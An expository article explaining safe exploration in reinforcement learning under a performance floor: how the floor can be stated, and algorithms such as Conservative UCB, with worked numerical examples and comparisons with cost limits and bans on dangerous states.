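# Safe exploration under a performance floor: limiting what a reinforcement learning system loses while it collects data

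## Why learning costs performance, and what a performance floor is for

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts what it does next. To improve, it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those will do worse than what it was doing before. Safe exploration is the study of how to gather this experience without unacceptable harm or loss. One way is to set a performance floor, a minimum level of performance that the learner must stay above while it collects data. The floor is usually a fixed share of what the existing system earns.

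*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) explains the need for a floor with a fictional company called Zonlex. Its website earns a little money from every click, and its best engineers have tuned the page for years. The manager suspects that another version would earn much more, but Zonlex needs cash to operate and can never afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue. Standard learning algorithms experiment heavily at first, so she is afraid to use one, but she can't find the better page without one.

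Internet companies usually handle this with an A/B test, which sends a small share of visitors to the alternatives. If that share is 10%, the expected loss cannot exceed 10%, even if the alternatives earn nothing. But when the best version is only slightly better than the next best, telling them apart takes a very large number of visitors, and therefore a long time. A company that stops the test early gives up the improvement it was looking for. Meanwhile, the company learns nothing about the new pages from the other 90% of visitors, who keep seeing the old page even after there is enough evidence to show that some of the new ones are safe to use more widely.

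### Policies, bandits and decision processes

An action is a choice the learner can make, here which version of the page to show. The reward is the number the learner receives after acting, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and its value is the expected total reward it earns. The baseline policy, π0, is the one already in use. If the old page gets a click from half its visitors, the baseline's value per round, μ0, is 0.5. The tolerated loss, α, is the fraction of μ0 that the company can tolerate losing. The floor is (1 − α)μ0, which for α = 0.1 is 0.45 clicks per visitor on average.

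The website is an example of a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one action (an "arm") and sees the reward for that action but not what the others would have given. Its choice does not affect the situation in the next round, so showing one visitor a bad page does not change who arrives next. In a contextual bandit the learner also sees something about the situation before choosing, such as what the visitor has bought before, but its choice still does not affect later situations.

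In a Markov decision process, the current state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and rewards accumulate over time. For example, a helicopter's position and speed now depend on what the pilot did a second ago. Learning often proceeds in episodes, which are runs of a fixed number of steps from a starting state. In that case, the value of a policy is its expected total reward over one episode, and V0 is the value of the baseline. Floors are much harder to keep in this setting. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can look harmless in a single step and still lead to states from which the learner cannot get back above the floor.

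### What exploration costs

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated problem with five arms: a default with mean reward 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. Suppose each arm is a web page and its mean reward is its click rate. Regret is the total expected reward lost compared with always following the best policy. A company that keeps its old page forever loses 0.1 clicks per visitor, the baseline gap Δ0, so after 10,000 visitors its regret is 1,000 clicks and still rising at the same rate. A company that shows all five pages equally often averages 0.46 clicks per visitor, so it loses 0.14 per visitor, more than if it had kept the old page. Exploring is worth that loss only if it eventually stops, which it can do only once the learner knows which page is best.

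How soon that happens depends on confidence intervals. Suppose 100 visitors see a new page and 55 of them click. The observed rate is 0.55, but it depends partly on chance. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains the true rate with 95% probability. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln 40 / 2n), where n is the number of visitors. For n = 100 that is about 0.14 either way, so the true rate could be anything from 0.41 to 0.69, and the new page may be much better or much worse than the old one. Halving the width of the interval takes four times the data. To separate a page at 0.6 from a page at 0.5, with intervals narrow enough not to overlap, the company needs about 740 visitors for each. If the two rates differ by only 0.01, it needs about 74,000 for each, which illustrates the manager's objection to A/B tests.

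The standard rule for exploring makes direct use of these intervals. It goes by the name of upper confidence bound, or UCB, and its principle is optimism: treat every action as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the usual version. Play each action once. After that, in round t, play the action with the highest value of

observed average + √(2 ln t / n),

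where n is now the number of times the learner has played that action. The second term is a bonus for ignorance. It is large for actions with little data and shrinks as the data come in. An action can therefore come out on top because it has done well or because the learner knows little about it, and in the second case playing it supplies the missing knowledge.

Optimism works in the long run because the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of time. As long as the intervals hold, UCB plays an action whose value is Δ below the best only while its bonus is at least Δ/2, and that stops once n exceeds 8 ln t / Δ². *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) uses this argument to prove that with K actions, the regret after T rounds is at most (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K, where Δ is now the gap between the best action and the next best, so the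 average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

This guarantee is less reassuring to the manager than it looks, because with five pages (K = 5) and Δ = 0.1, the bound stays above the regret of simply keeping the old page until about 43,000 visitors have come. UCB usually does far better than its bound, but its early rounds are still bad. At the start every bonus is large and about the same size, so differences between the observed averages hardly matter and the algorithm spreads its choices almost evenly. With Wu and colleagues' numbers this does little harm, since choosing evenly earns 0.46 clicks per visitor and the floor is 0.45. But if the three worse pages had a click rate of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and every observed average happened to match the true rate, UCB would earn only about 0.41 clicks per visitor over the first 50 visitors. Its running average would return to the floor after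 roughly 160 visitors and reach the old page's 0.5 after roughly 560. Nobody at Zonlex can say in advance which of these two cases they are in, because the experiment is how they learn the click rates.

Those visitor counts are small because the differences between the pages are large. With realistic click rates, the period of poor performance lasts much longer, and the company may not wait for it to end. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of the traffic only while its losses stay under a threshold. The algorithm would eventually outperform the existing strategy, but the manager may stop it before then. A performance floor builds the manager's limit on losses into the algorithm.

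### From avoiding traps to keeping a floor

Early work on safe exploration mostly aimed to prevent accidents. Hans and other engineers at Siemens wanted to use reinforcement learning on industrial plants without breaking them. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defined a transition as fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold, and added a backup policy to return the plant to familiar, safe states. The paper tested this on a simplified gas turbine, where more fuel gives more power but also causes humming that can damage the machine. Many of the turbine's states have an acceptable current reward even though a fatal transition can no longer be avoided. In both experiments, the learner avoided every fatal transition and still gathered enough data to find a policy that earned as much as the optimal one.

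Most exploration guarantees assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other (ergodicity), which is false for a helicopter that can crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead requires that, whenever someone recalls the learner, it can return to its starting point with a chosen probability. Deciding exactly whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so the paper enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. In a simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Mars, an ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and stopped exploring, so one with a 98% chance of getting back learned more than twice as much about the terrain, measured by uncertainty removed. A follow-up, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), found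 on similar terrain that a rover needs both safe ground and a way back. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proved negative results for learners in worlds where some mistakes are permanent, and proposed leaving the exploring to a mentor.

An early mention of the performance floor appears in a 2011 workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel, which listed three possible meanings of safe exploration: being able to return, staying within a set of states that an expert has marked as safe, and keeping expected reward above a minimum while exploring. Their example of the third was a chemical plant that tunes its process to cut costs but must keep covering its expenses. Their experiments tested only the ability to return. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divided the field into methods that change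 what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores. They put a minimum on expected return in the first group and considered it suitable when a reasonably good policy already exists. They also warned that optimism towards unknown states can itself be unsafe, since unknown states are often dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, also criticised common exploration rules, which pick actions at random or favour untried ones without trying to avoid danger. It suggested, among other things, learning a baseline policy from demonstrations and limiting how far exploration strays from it.

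Wu and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, as far as they knew, nobody in reinforcement learning had considered constraining the return during learning. The chemical plant example shows that this claim was a little too strong. They added an algorithm that provably stays at or above the floor in every round, with high probability, and calculated how much reward the learner loses by doing so. Kazerouni and colleagues extended the approach to contextual bandits, and Garcelon and colleagues to Markov decision processes. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends it to learners that never see a reward and only observe which of two options a user prefers.

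A floor and a ban on irreversible states protect against different things. The floor applies only to total reward, so Zonlex can meet it even if some visitors see a very bad page, and a plant could in principle meet it until it explodes. García and Fernández list this among the drawbacks of constraints on return, which do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. A floor on total reward therefore suits problems in which losses add up and later gains can make up for them. Where a single action can do permanent damage, the learner also needs a separate safeguard.

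### Where a baseline exists

This kind of floor requires a baseline that people trust and whose value they know, at least roughly. For an online service, the baseline is the page, price or advertising strategy it runs today. Lattimore and Szepesvári write in *Bandit Algorithms* that major technology companies already use bandit algorithms for news recommendation, dynamic pricing and ad placement. Hans and colleagues note that an industrial plant already running without reinforcement learning usually has a basic controller, which can serve as the baseline. In agriculture, the baseline can be a farmer's existing strategy. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) uses this example on the grounds that plenty of past data make the strategy's average reward easy to estimate.

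Years of records from the old page give a very good estimate of what that page earns, but they may contain almost nothing about the alternatives. Kazerouni and colleagues note that in their setting, data from the baseline's choices give information about the unknown parameters only in the directions those choices cover. The more closely a learner keeps to the baseline, the safer it is and the less it learns. The questions are then how a learner can try new actions while keeping its losses within the stated bound, and how good the resulting data can be, both for improving the policy and for judging policies that nobody has yet run.

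## Stating the floor: compared with what, over what period, with what certainty

An instruction such as "never lose more than 10%" is too vague for an algorithm to follow. It leaves open what the 10% is a share of, whether a good day can make up for a bad one, and whether a loss caused by bad luck counts as a violation. The answers determine which algorithms are suitable and how much they can explore, so the floor needs to be defined first.

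### Compared with what

The most common floor is a fraction of the baseline's value: (1 − α)μ0 per round, or (1 − α)V0 per episode. This makes sense when reward has a natural zero, as clicks and revenue do. Suppose Zonlex's engineers add one point to the score for every visit, whether or not the visitor clicks. The old page's value rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so a 10% tolerance rises from 0.05 to 0.15 per visitor, although the website hasn't changed. Negative rewards are a worse problem, because the baseline then fails its own floor. If a plant's reward is minus its running costs and the baseline earns −10 a day, a 10% tolerance sets the floor at −9. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), which uses a fractional floor, assumes that baseline rewards are positive.

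An absolute tolerance avoids both problems. It sets the floor at V0 − κ, where the margin κ is in units of reward. A fractional floor is the case κ = αV0. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) states the floor as a plain number, so its algorithm doesn't need to know V0.

In a contextual bandit, the baseline's expected reward changes from round to round. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) sets the floor at (1 − α) times what the baseline's choices would have earned in the same situations. If a website's visitors are less inclined to click this month, the floor falls. This makes the floor a fair test of the learner, but a company that meets it may still earn too little to pay its fixed bills.

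*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), like many other papers, assumes that the baseline's value is known. When it is not, bounding an action's reward and the floor separately can reject even the baseline, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*. Suppose the floor is 90% of the old page's click rate, and the data show only that this rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the highest possible floor from the page's lowest possible rate gives 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14. This wrongly suggests a violation, because the page has only one true rate and always earns more than 90% of it. Cheng instead estimates the difference between an action's reward and the floor directly.

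The tolerance can also include a lump sum. Cheng's floor has a reserve R0, which the company sets in advance:

R0 + (learner's expected reward so far) − (1 − α)(baseline's expected reward so far) ≥ 0.

With R0 = 0, the learner must start with actions already known to be good enough. A positive reserve is an amount the company is prepared to lose on top of the fraction.

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, drop the fraction. Their algorithm's expected total loss relative to the baseline grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When the number of visitors rises from 10,000 to a million, the loss that a 10% tolerance allows Zonlex rises a hundredfold, from 500 clicks to 50,000, while the logarithm rises by half. The logarithmic guarantee requires a baseline that already does some exploring. In their setting, an action combines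 several components, such as the roads in a route, and the baseline must use every component with some positive probability. Hu and colleagues prove that without this condition, such a tight floor can force regret to grow almost in proportion to time.

### Over what period

Write μ(a₁), μ(a₂) and so on for the expected rewards of the actions that the learner takes. The floor that Wu and colleagues use is cumulative and applies at all times:

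μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)μ0t for every round t.

The left side minus the right side is the exploration budget. Each round of the baseline adds αμ0 to it, and actions below the floor reduce it. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, showing the old page to nine visitors adds 0.45 clicks to the budget, just enough to show the tenth visitor a page that might get no clicks.

A stricter floor applies to every episode separately. Li and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

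V(πₖ) ≥ V0 − κ for every episode k,

where πₖ is the policy that the learner runs in episode k and δ is a small failure probability chosen in advance. The bandit version, μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)μ0 in every round, remains in use, for example in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026). Under either version, good results in the past don't permit a bad one now, so there is no budget to save.

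Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and the tolerated loss is 10%, so the per-episode floor is 9. A learner runs eight policies with the following values:

| Episode | Value of the policy | Total so far | Cumulative floor | Budget | Meets the per-episode floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 36 | 4 | yes |
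| 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 10 | 55 | 54 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | 12 | 67 | 63 | 4 | yes |
| 8 | 6 | 73 | 72 | 1 | no |

The total never drops below the cumulative floor, but episodes 5 and 8 fall below the per-episode floor. If an episode is a day's trading on a website, these shortfalls hardly matter. But if each episode is the treatment of a different patient, the fifth patient gets half the usual benefit and gains nothing from the seventh patient's good result. A learner that meets the per-episode floor in every episode always meets the cumulative floor too.

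The order of the episodes also matters. If the episode worth 5 came first, the total after eight episodes would still be 73, but the learner would be below the cumulative floor from the first episode to the fourth. A floor that applies only at the end would allow this, because the inequality has to hold only in the last round. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, an algorithm designed for an end-only floor had low regret because it was free to explore in the early rounds, but it broke the all-times floor in those rounds. Zonlex needs cash throughout, so it could not use that algorithm.

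A compromise is to require the cumulative inequality only at checkpoints, at rounds m, 2m, 3m and so on. Between checkpoints the learner may fall below the usual floor, as long as playing the baseline from then on would bring it back by the next checkpoint. With r rounds left until that checkpoint, the total can be as much as αμ0r below the floor. Suppose Zonlex gets 7,000 visitors a week and its manager looks at the figures every Sunday. The learner could show the first 700 visitors a page that earns nothing and the other 6,300 the old page, and finish the week with an expected 3,150 clicks, exactly the floor. A floor that applied at all times would rule out showing the new page to the first visitor.

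In their bandit paper, Garcelon and colleagues prove that the extra regret due to the floor can disappear when the checkpoints are far enough apart. They also use a dataset of joke ratings to simulate learning a new user's taste. As they widened the gap between checkpoints from 5% to 12% of the run, the results moved towards those of an algorithm with no floor. But the learner needs the approximate times of the checks in advance. If an auditor can arrive at any moment, the learner must meet the floor in every round.

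### Expected or realised reward

All the formulas so far use expected rewards, but Zonlex's income depends on the rewards it actually receives. If the floor applied to those instead, even the old page, which sets the floor, could violate it by chance. Half of all visitors to the old page don't click, so in half of all runs the total after the first visitor is 0, below the floor of 0.45. After 100 visitors, the total is below the floor of 45 in about 14% of runs. After 10,000 visitors, chance hardly matters, because the total typically varies by about 50 clicks and the tolerated loss is 500.

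Most papers count the expected rewards of the actions the learner chose, and require the floor to hold with probability 1 − δ throughout the run. An unlucky sequence of rewards is then not in itself a violation, and Cheng warns that the guarantee does not cover every realised sequence. With δ = 0.05, the floor may fail at some point in up to 5% of runs, and the guarantee does not limit how far performance falls below it in those runs.

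A weaker requirement averages over the learner's choices as well, so the floor has to hold only on average across many repetitions of the whole experiment. Suppose an algorithm finds a good page in half of its runs and earns 0.6 clicks per visitor, but settles on a bad one in the other half and earns 0.35. Its average of 0.475 is above the floor of 0.45, yet half the companies using it would be well below the floor. Wu and colleagues show that when expected rewards are never negative, a learner with the high-probability guarantee can also meet the averaged one by slightly reducing its tolerance. Over n rounds, it sets δ = 1/n and reduces the tolerance from α to (α − δ)/(1 − δ). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the tolerance drops only to about 0.0999.

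### Four conditions for decision processes

When actions affect later states, a policy's reward depends on the state in which the learner starts running it. Garcelon and colleagues considered four ways to write the floor for this case. Below, π₁, …, πₜ are the policies in use at steps 1 to t, and each condition must hold for every t.

The long-run average condition uses each policy's gain g, which is the average reward per step that it would earn if it ran forever:

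g(π₁) + … + g(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α)t·g(π0).

Garcelon and colleagues reject it because what a policy earns in a limited time can be far from its gain. For example, a maintenance policy might shut a plant for ten days and then earn 12 a day, against the baseline's 10. Its gain is 12, so the condition holds from the first day, even though the plant is earning nothing. If the learner switches every ten days to another policy of this kind, the plant never earns anything and the condition still holds.

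The realised-reward condition compares the rewards that the learner received with those that the baseline would have received:

r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(r₁ᵇ + … + rₜᵇ).

Garcelon and colleagues call this desirable in principle but impossible to achieve, since even the optimal policy can violate it through bad luck. Allowing for luck would require extra slack proportional to √t, and they object that this would make the condition looser over time. The total slack does grow, but the tolerated loss grows in proportion to t, so the slack becomes smaller relative to it. For the old page, a slack of two standard deviations is 10 clicks after 100 visitors, twice the tolerated loss of 5. After 10,000 visitors, it is 100 clicks, a fifth of the tolerated loss of 500. The objection is therefore strongest at the start, when the learner also explores most.

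The full-expectation condition averages over everything that could happen:

E[r₁ + … + rₜ | learning algorithm] ≥ (1 − α)E[r₁ + … + rₜ | π0].

The learner is compared with a baseline that has run from the same starting state since the beginning. This is the right comparison for a decision process. If the learner has worn out a machine, the floor is still based on what the baseline would have earned with a machine in good order. Going back to the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget, because the baseline now has to work from a worse state.

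Garcelon and colleagues reject this condition because the learner cannot check it. The left side is an average over many runs of the algorithm, and the learner sees only one run. It could estimate the average by building a model of the environment and simulating itself there, but that takes a great deal of computation, and the error in the estimate grows with t.

The condition they adopt, and which their algorithm CUCRL2 enforces, takes the expectation given the policies executed:

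E[r₁ + … + rₜ | π₁, …, πₜ] ≥ (1 − α)E[r₁ + … + rₜ | π0], with high probability.

To read the left side, take the list of policies that the learner has run, treat it as fixed, and ask what it would earn on average if someone ran it again from the start. The condition counts reward as it accumulates, so the plant's shutdown days count in full. It averages out lucky and unlucky rewards, and the learner can check it using the data from its single run. The list of policies still depends on chance, which is why the condition can hold only with high probability. When learning proceeds in episodes, it becomes

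V(π₁) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α)kV0 for every episode k,

which is the cumulative bandit floor with policies in place of actions.

This condition applies to the average over hypothetical reruns, so it can still hold if a policy with a small chance of wrecking the plant does so in the actual run.

### When a floor on realised reward is possible

Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, guarantee what Garcelon and colleagues call impossible. Their floor for bandits applies to the rewards received, in every round and with certainty:

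r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)μ0t for every t.

Their algorithm adds up the rewards so far and counts the next new action's reward as 0. If the total would still meet the floor, it tries the action, and otherwise it plays the baseline. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it plays the baseline for nine rounds and tries a new action in the tenth. If the reward is 1, the total is 5.5, enough for two more tries even if both give 0. If the reward is 0, the algorithm has to play the baseline nine more times before it can try a new action again.

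The two papers don't contradict each other, because Du and colleagues make assumptions that fail in a general decision process. Their baseline always gives the same known reward, μ0, so the learner can calculate the floor in advance. Rewards are never negative, which limits how much a single try can lose. Actions also have no lasting effects, so however badly a try turns out, the baseline still gives μ0 in the next round, which a general decision process does not guarantee.

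Du and colleagues note that the baseline's reward may instead vary within a known positive interval. For a fixed floor to hold with certainty, the bottom of that interval must be no lower than the floor, or a run of poor baseline rewards would break it. One of their examples, an investor who can always leave money in a bank deposit, fits the assumptions well. The old web page violates them because any single visitor may yield no reward. In 2016, Wu and colleagues had used the same worst-case test for rewards chosen by an adversary, also with a baseline that gives a fixed reward.

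### Reward floors, cost limits and banned states

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning limits something other than reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, such as wear on a machine, and the aim is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ,

where V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost of an episode and ξ is the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular formulations. They also describe bans on dangerous states, which limit either the expected number of visits to such states or the probability of ever entering one:

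P(the learner enters an unsafe state during the episode) ≤ ξ.

The probability of entering is never greater than the expected number of visits, so a limit on visits also limits the probability.

Li and colleagues observe that a per-episode reward floor is mathematically a special case of a cost limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, define the cost of a step as 1 − r. The floor V(π) ≥ V0 − κ is then equivalent to V_c(π) ≤ H − V0 + κ. In practice, a reward floor limits losses in the quantity that the learner is trying to increase, while a cost limit usually concerns something else. They can also differ in when they apply. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out that common methods for constrained problems typically meet the limit only after a possibly unbounded number of violations during training.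 *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the limit to hold during training as well.

A chemical plant can meet its reward floor and still explode. Suppose it earns 100 a day under its baseline, and its owners tolerate a 10% loss, so the floor is 90. A new policy earns 105 on a normal day but has a one in 1,000 chance each day of an explosion, which the reward function records as a day with no income. The policy's expected reward is 0.999 × 105, or about 104.9, which is higher than the baseline's and meets both the cumulative and per-episode floors. But over 1,000 days, the chance of at least one explosion is 63%.

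Penalizing the explosion in the reward helps only if the penalty is more than about 14,900, or 149 days' income, the point at which the expected reward drops below 90. Even then, the learner has to find out that the danger exists, and there is a 61% chance that the first 500 days pass without an explosion. Li and colleagues motivate their per-episode floor with a robot that should learn to walk without suffering any damage, but a floor on expected reward cannot guarantee that, because a policy under which the robot occasionally falls and breaks can still have a high enough average.

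A separate limit on the probability of an explosion, say one in 10,000 per day, would rule out the new policy. But it takes about 30,000 days without an explosion to show with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit, so the evidence has to come from engineering knowledge or simulation and not from trying the policy out. Castellano and colleagues study a stricter limit, under which the total damage D₁ + D₂ + … in a run must satisfy

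P(D₁ + D₂ + … ≤ Δ) = 1.

Here Δ is the number of units of damage that the system can take. Any outcome with a positive probability counts, so an explosion that would do more than Δ units of damage rules out the new policy, whether its chance is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. To apply this limit, the learner has to know which outcomes are possible.

Each form of floor or limit suits different situations, and a system can combine several:

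| Form | Situations it suits |
|---|---|
| Fractional tolerance | Reward has a natural zero and the baseline earns a positive amount, as with clicks or revenue |
| Absolute margin | Rewards can be negative or their zero is arbitrary, or the organisation has fixed bills |
| Cumulative floor at all times | Losses and gains add up, but the organisation can never afford to be far behind |
| Cumulative floor at checkpoints | Someone reviews results on a known schedule, and temporary losses in between are acceptable |
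| Floor at the end only | Only the final total matters, and the organisation can finance early losses |
| Floor in every round or episode | Each episode affects a different person, or a later gain cannot make up for a bad episode |
| Realised reward, with certainty | The baseline pays a known, steady amount and actions have no lasting effects |
| Expected reward given the actions or policies executed, with high probability | Rewards are noisy and the run is long enough for luck to average out |
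| Expected reward averaged over all runs | One organisation runs many independent copies and cares about their combined result |
| Limit on expected cost | The harm is separate from the reward, and occasional harm is acceptable if the average is low |
| Ban on dangerous states, or a limit that holds with probability 1 | A single event can do permanent damage, and people know in advance which states or outcomes are dangerous |

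## Exploring on a budget when actions have no lasting effects

In a bandit problem, a bad choice lowers the reward only in that round. A learner under a cumulative floor can therefore build up an exploration budget by using the baseline before it tries something new. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, showing the old page to nine visitors builds up enough budget to show an untried page to one visitor.

A learner that followed this rule forever would send 10% of visitors to new pages, which is no better than the manager's A/B test. A learner can explore faster by using the data it collects. Once a page has probably earned something, trying it again uses less of the budget, and once it has probably earned more than the floor, showing it adds to the budget.

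### Conservative UCB

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues proposed, Conservative UCB, adds a budget check to the optimistic rule of UCB. In each round t it takes these steps:

1. For each new action, compute a confidence interval: the observed average plus or minus √(ψ(n)/n), where n is the number of times the learner has played the action. The lower end is never below 0. An untried action has a lower bound of 0 and no upper limit.
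2. Pick the action with the highest upper bound as the candidate.
3. Work out a lower confidence bound on the budget if the candidate were played now: ξ = (lower bounds of all actions played so far, added up) + (lower bound of the candidate) − (1 − α)μ0t. Plays of the baseline count as μ0 each.
4. If ξ is at least 0, play the candidate. Otherwise play the baseline.

A simple choice for ψ(n) is 2 ln(Kn³/δ), where K is the number of new actions. It makes the intervals wide enough to hold for all actions and all rounds at once, with probability about 1 − δ.

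Here is a run with a single new page whose true click rate is 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the observed average always equals the true rate and the intervals extend 2/√n in each direction, about four standard deviations.

| Visitor | Earlier visitors to old page | Earlier visitors to new page | New page's lower bound | ξ | Page shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | old |
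| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | old |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | new |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.45 | old |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | new |
| 120 | 108 | 11 | 0 | 0 | new |
| 121 | 108 | 12 | 0.02 | −0.16 | old |
| 125 | 112 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.04 | new |
| 176 | 137 | 38 | 0.28 | 0.05 | new |
| 238 | 137 | 100 | 0.40 | 1.80 | new |

Up to visitor 120, every tenth visitor sees the new page. Then the new page's lower bound rises above 0. Because step 3 applies the latest bound to all earlier tries, both past and new tries now use less of the budget, and the next try comes after four visitors to the old page instead of nine. Visitor 175 is the last to see the old page. After 178 tries, the new page's lower bound passes 0.45, and each further try adds to the budget.

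If the new page's click rate were 0.2, its lower bound would stay at 0 and it would keep getting every tenth visitor. After 45 tries its upper bound would drop below 0.5, and the algorithm would stop showing it. By then 450 visitors would have come, and the company would have lost an expected 13.5 clicks, fewer than the 22.5 it was willing to lose.

As long as all the intervals contain the true means, ξ is never higher than the true budget. The algorithm plays a new action only if ξ is at least 0, so the true budget cannot be negative afterwards, and playing the baseline always increases it. The floor therefore holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm picks its candidate, so the same check would work with a different exploration rule. But the intervals must be right, and if click rates change over time, an old estimate can make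 a bad page look safe.

### Saving first or saving as needed

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, does all its saving at the start. It plays the baseline until the budget covers the largest loss that ordinary UCB is likely to make over the whole run, and then lets UCB explore freely. Over n rounds that loss is of order

R = √(Kn ln(ln n / δ)),

so the saving takes about R/(αμ0) rounds. With four new pages, 10,000 visitors and δ = 1/10,000, R is about 680 if the constant in front is 1. The saving would then take about 13,500 visitors, more than the whole experiment has. Each of those rounds costs the baseline gap Δ0, so BudgetFirst can multiply the regret of UCB by a factor of order 1/(αμ0), here 20.

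Conservative UCB pays an additional term instead. Let Δᵢ be the gap between the best action and action i, and let L = ψ(n). Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the floor holds throughout and the regret is at most

Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ0/(αμ0) + (6L/(αμ0)) Σ Δ0/max(Δᵢ, Δ0 − Δᵢ).

The sum on the left runs over the new actions that are worse than the best one. It is the loss from ordinary learning, which UCB without a floor also incurs. The middle term is a small fixed loss from baseline plays, and it mostly accounts for the few extra tries that rounding adds for each action.

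The sum on the right, which comes from counting baseline plays, is the main source of the regret that the floor adds. In the last round in which the algorithm falls back on the baseline, ξ is negative, so the budget built up by baseline plays is less than the total shortfall counted against the new actions. The shortfall counted against one action is at most about 6L/max(Δᵢ, Δ0 − Δᵢ). It is small if the action is far below the best, because the algorithm soon drops it, and also if the action is far above the baseline, because its rewards soon make up the shortfall. Dividing the shortfall by αμ0 gives the number of baseline plays needed to cover it, and each of these plays adds Δ0 to the regret.

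In the worst case, the whole bound is of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ0). Wu and colleagues also prove a regret lower bound showing that, apart from the factor L, no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

The bound is more useful for showing how losses grow than for estimating their actual size. In the five-arm simulation described earlier, ordinary learning contributes about 60L to the bound and the floor contributes about 300L. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/10,000, L is about 76, so the bound is about 27,500, although keeping the default in every round would lose only 1,000.

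Wu and colleagues ran this problem about 4,000 times for each setting. As α approached 0, Conservative UCB's regret rose further above UCB's. At α = 0.1, its average regret came close to UCB's in long runs. BudgetFirst had to save a large budget before exploring. Unbalanced MOSS, which is designed for a floor that applies only at the end, broke the floor in early rounds. It also has to know μ0 in advance, and its guarantee does not hold with high probability.

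### Learning about many actions at once

A website may have thousands of combinations of headline, picture and visitor type, too many to test one by one. Kazerouni and colleagues describe each action in each situation by d numbers, called features, and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features with fixed but unknown weights. A click on one page then gives information about other pages with similar features.

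The Conservative Linear UCB algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights around its current best estimate. Its candidate action is the one that would be best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then finds the weights in the set that give the lowest total reward for all its exploratory choices so far plus the candidate. It plays the candidate if this total plus the known rewards from the baseline rounds meets the floor.

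They prove that the extra regret due to the floor does not grow with time. After m exploratory plays, the uncertainty about their total reward is roughly proportional to √m, while the reward that the floor allows the learner to lose on them is proportional to m. The allowance therefore eventually exceeds the uncertainty and stays above it. From then on the algorithm never needs the baseline again, as in the worked example after visitor 175.

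In simulations with 100 actions and four features, the baseline was the tenth-best action. Conservative Linear UCB at first played only the baseline, for longer when α was smaller, and its regret then approached that of the version without a floor. It never broke the floor in the first 1,000 rounds, which were the rounds checked for violations. The version without a floor broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

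### Less caution with the same floor

Conservative UCB often plays the baseline much longer than it needs to. In the worked example, ξ is exactly 0 for visitor 120, but the true budget is 7.2 clicks, because the new page has received more clicks than the floor requires all along. In their bandit paper, Garcelon and colleagues simulated an idealised version of the algorithm that is given the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as UCB's, so in that simulation nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from estimating the budget cautiously rather than from the floor itself.

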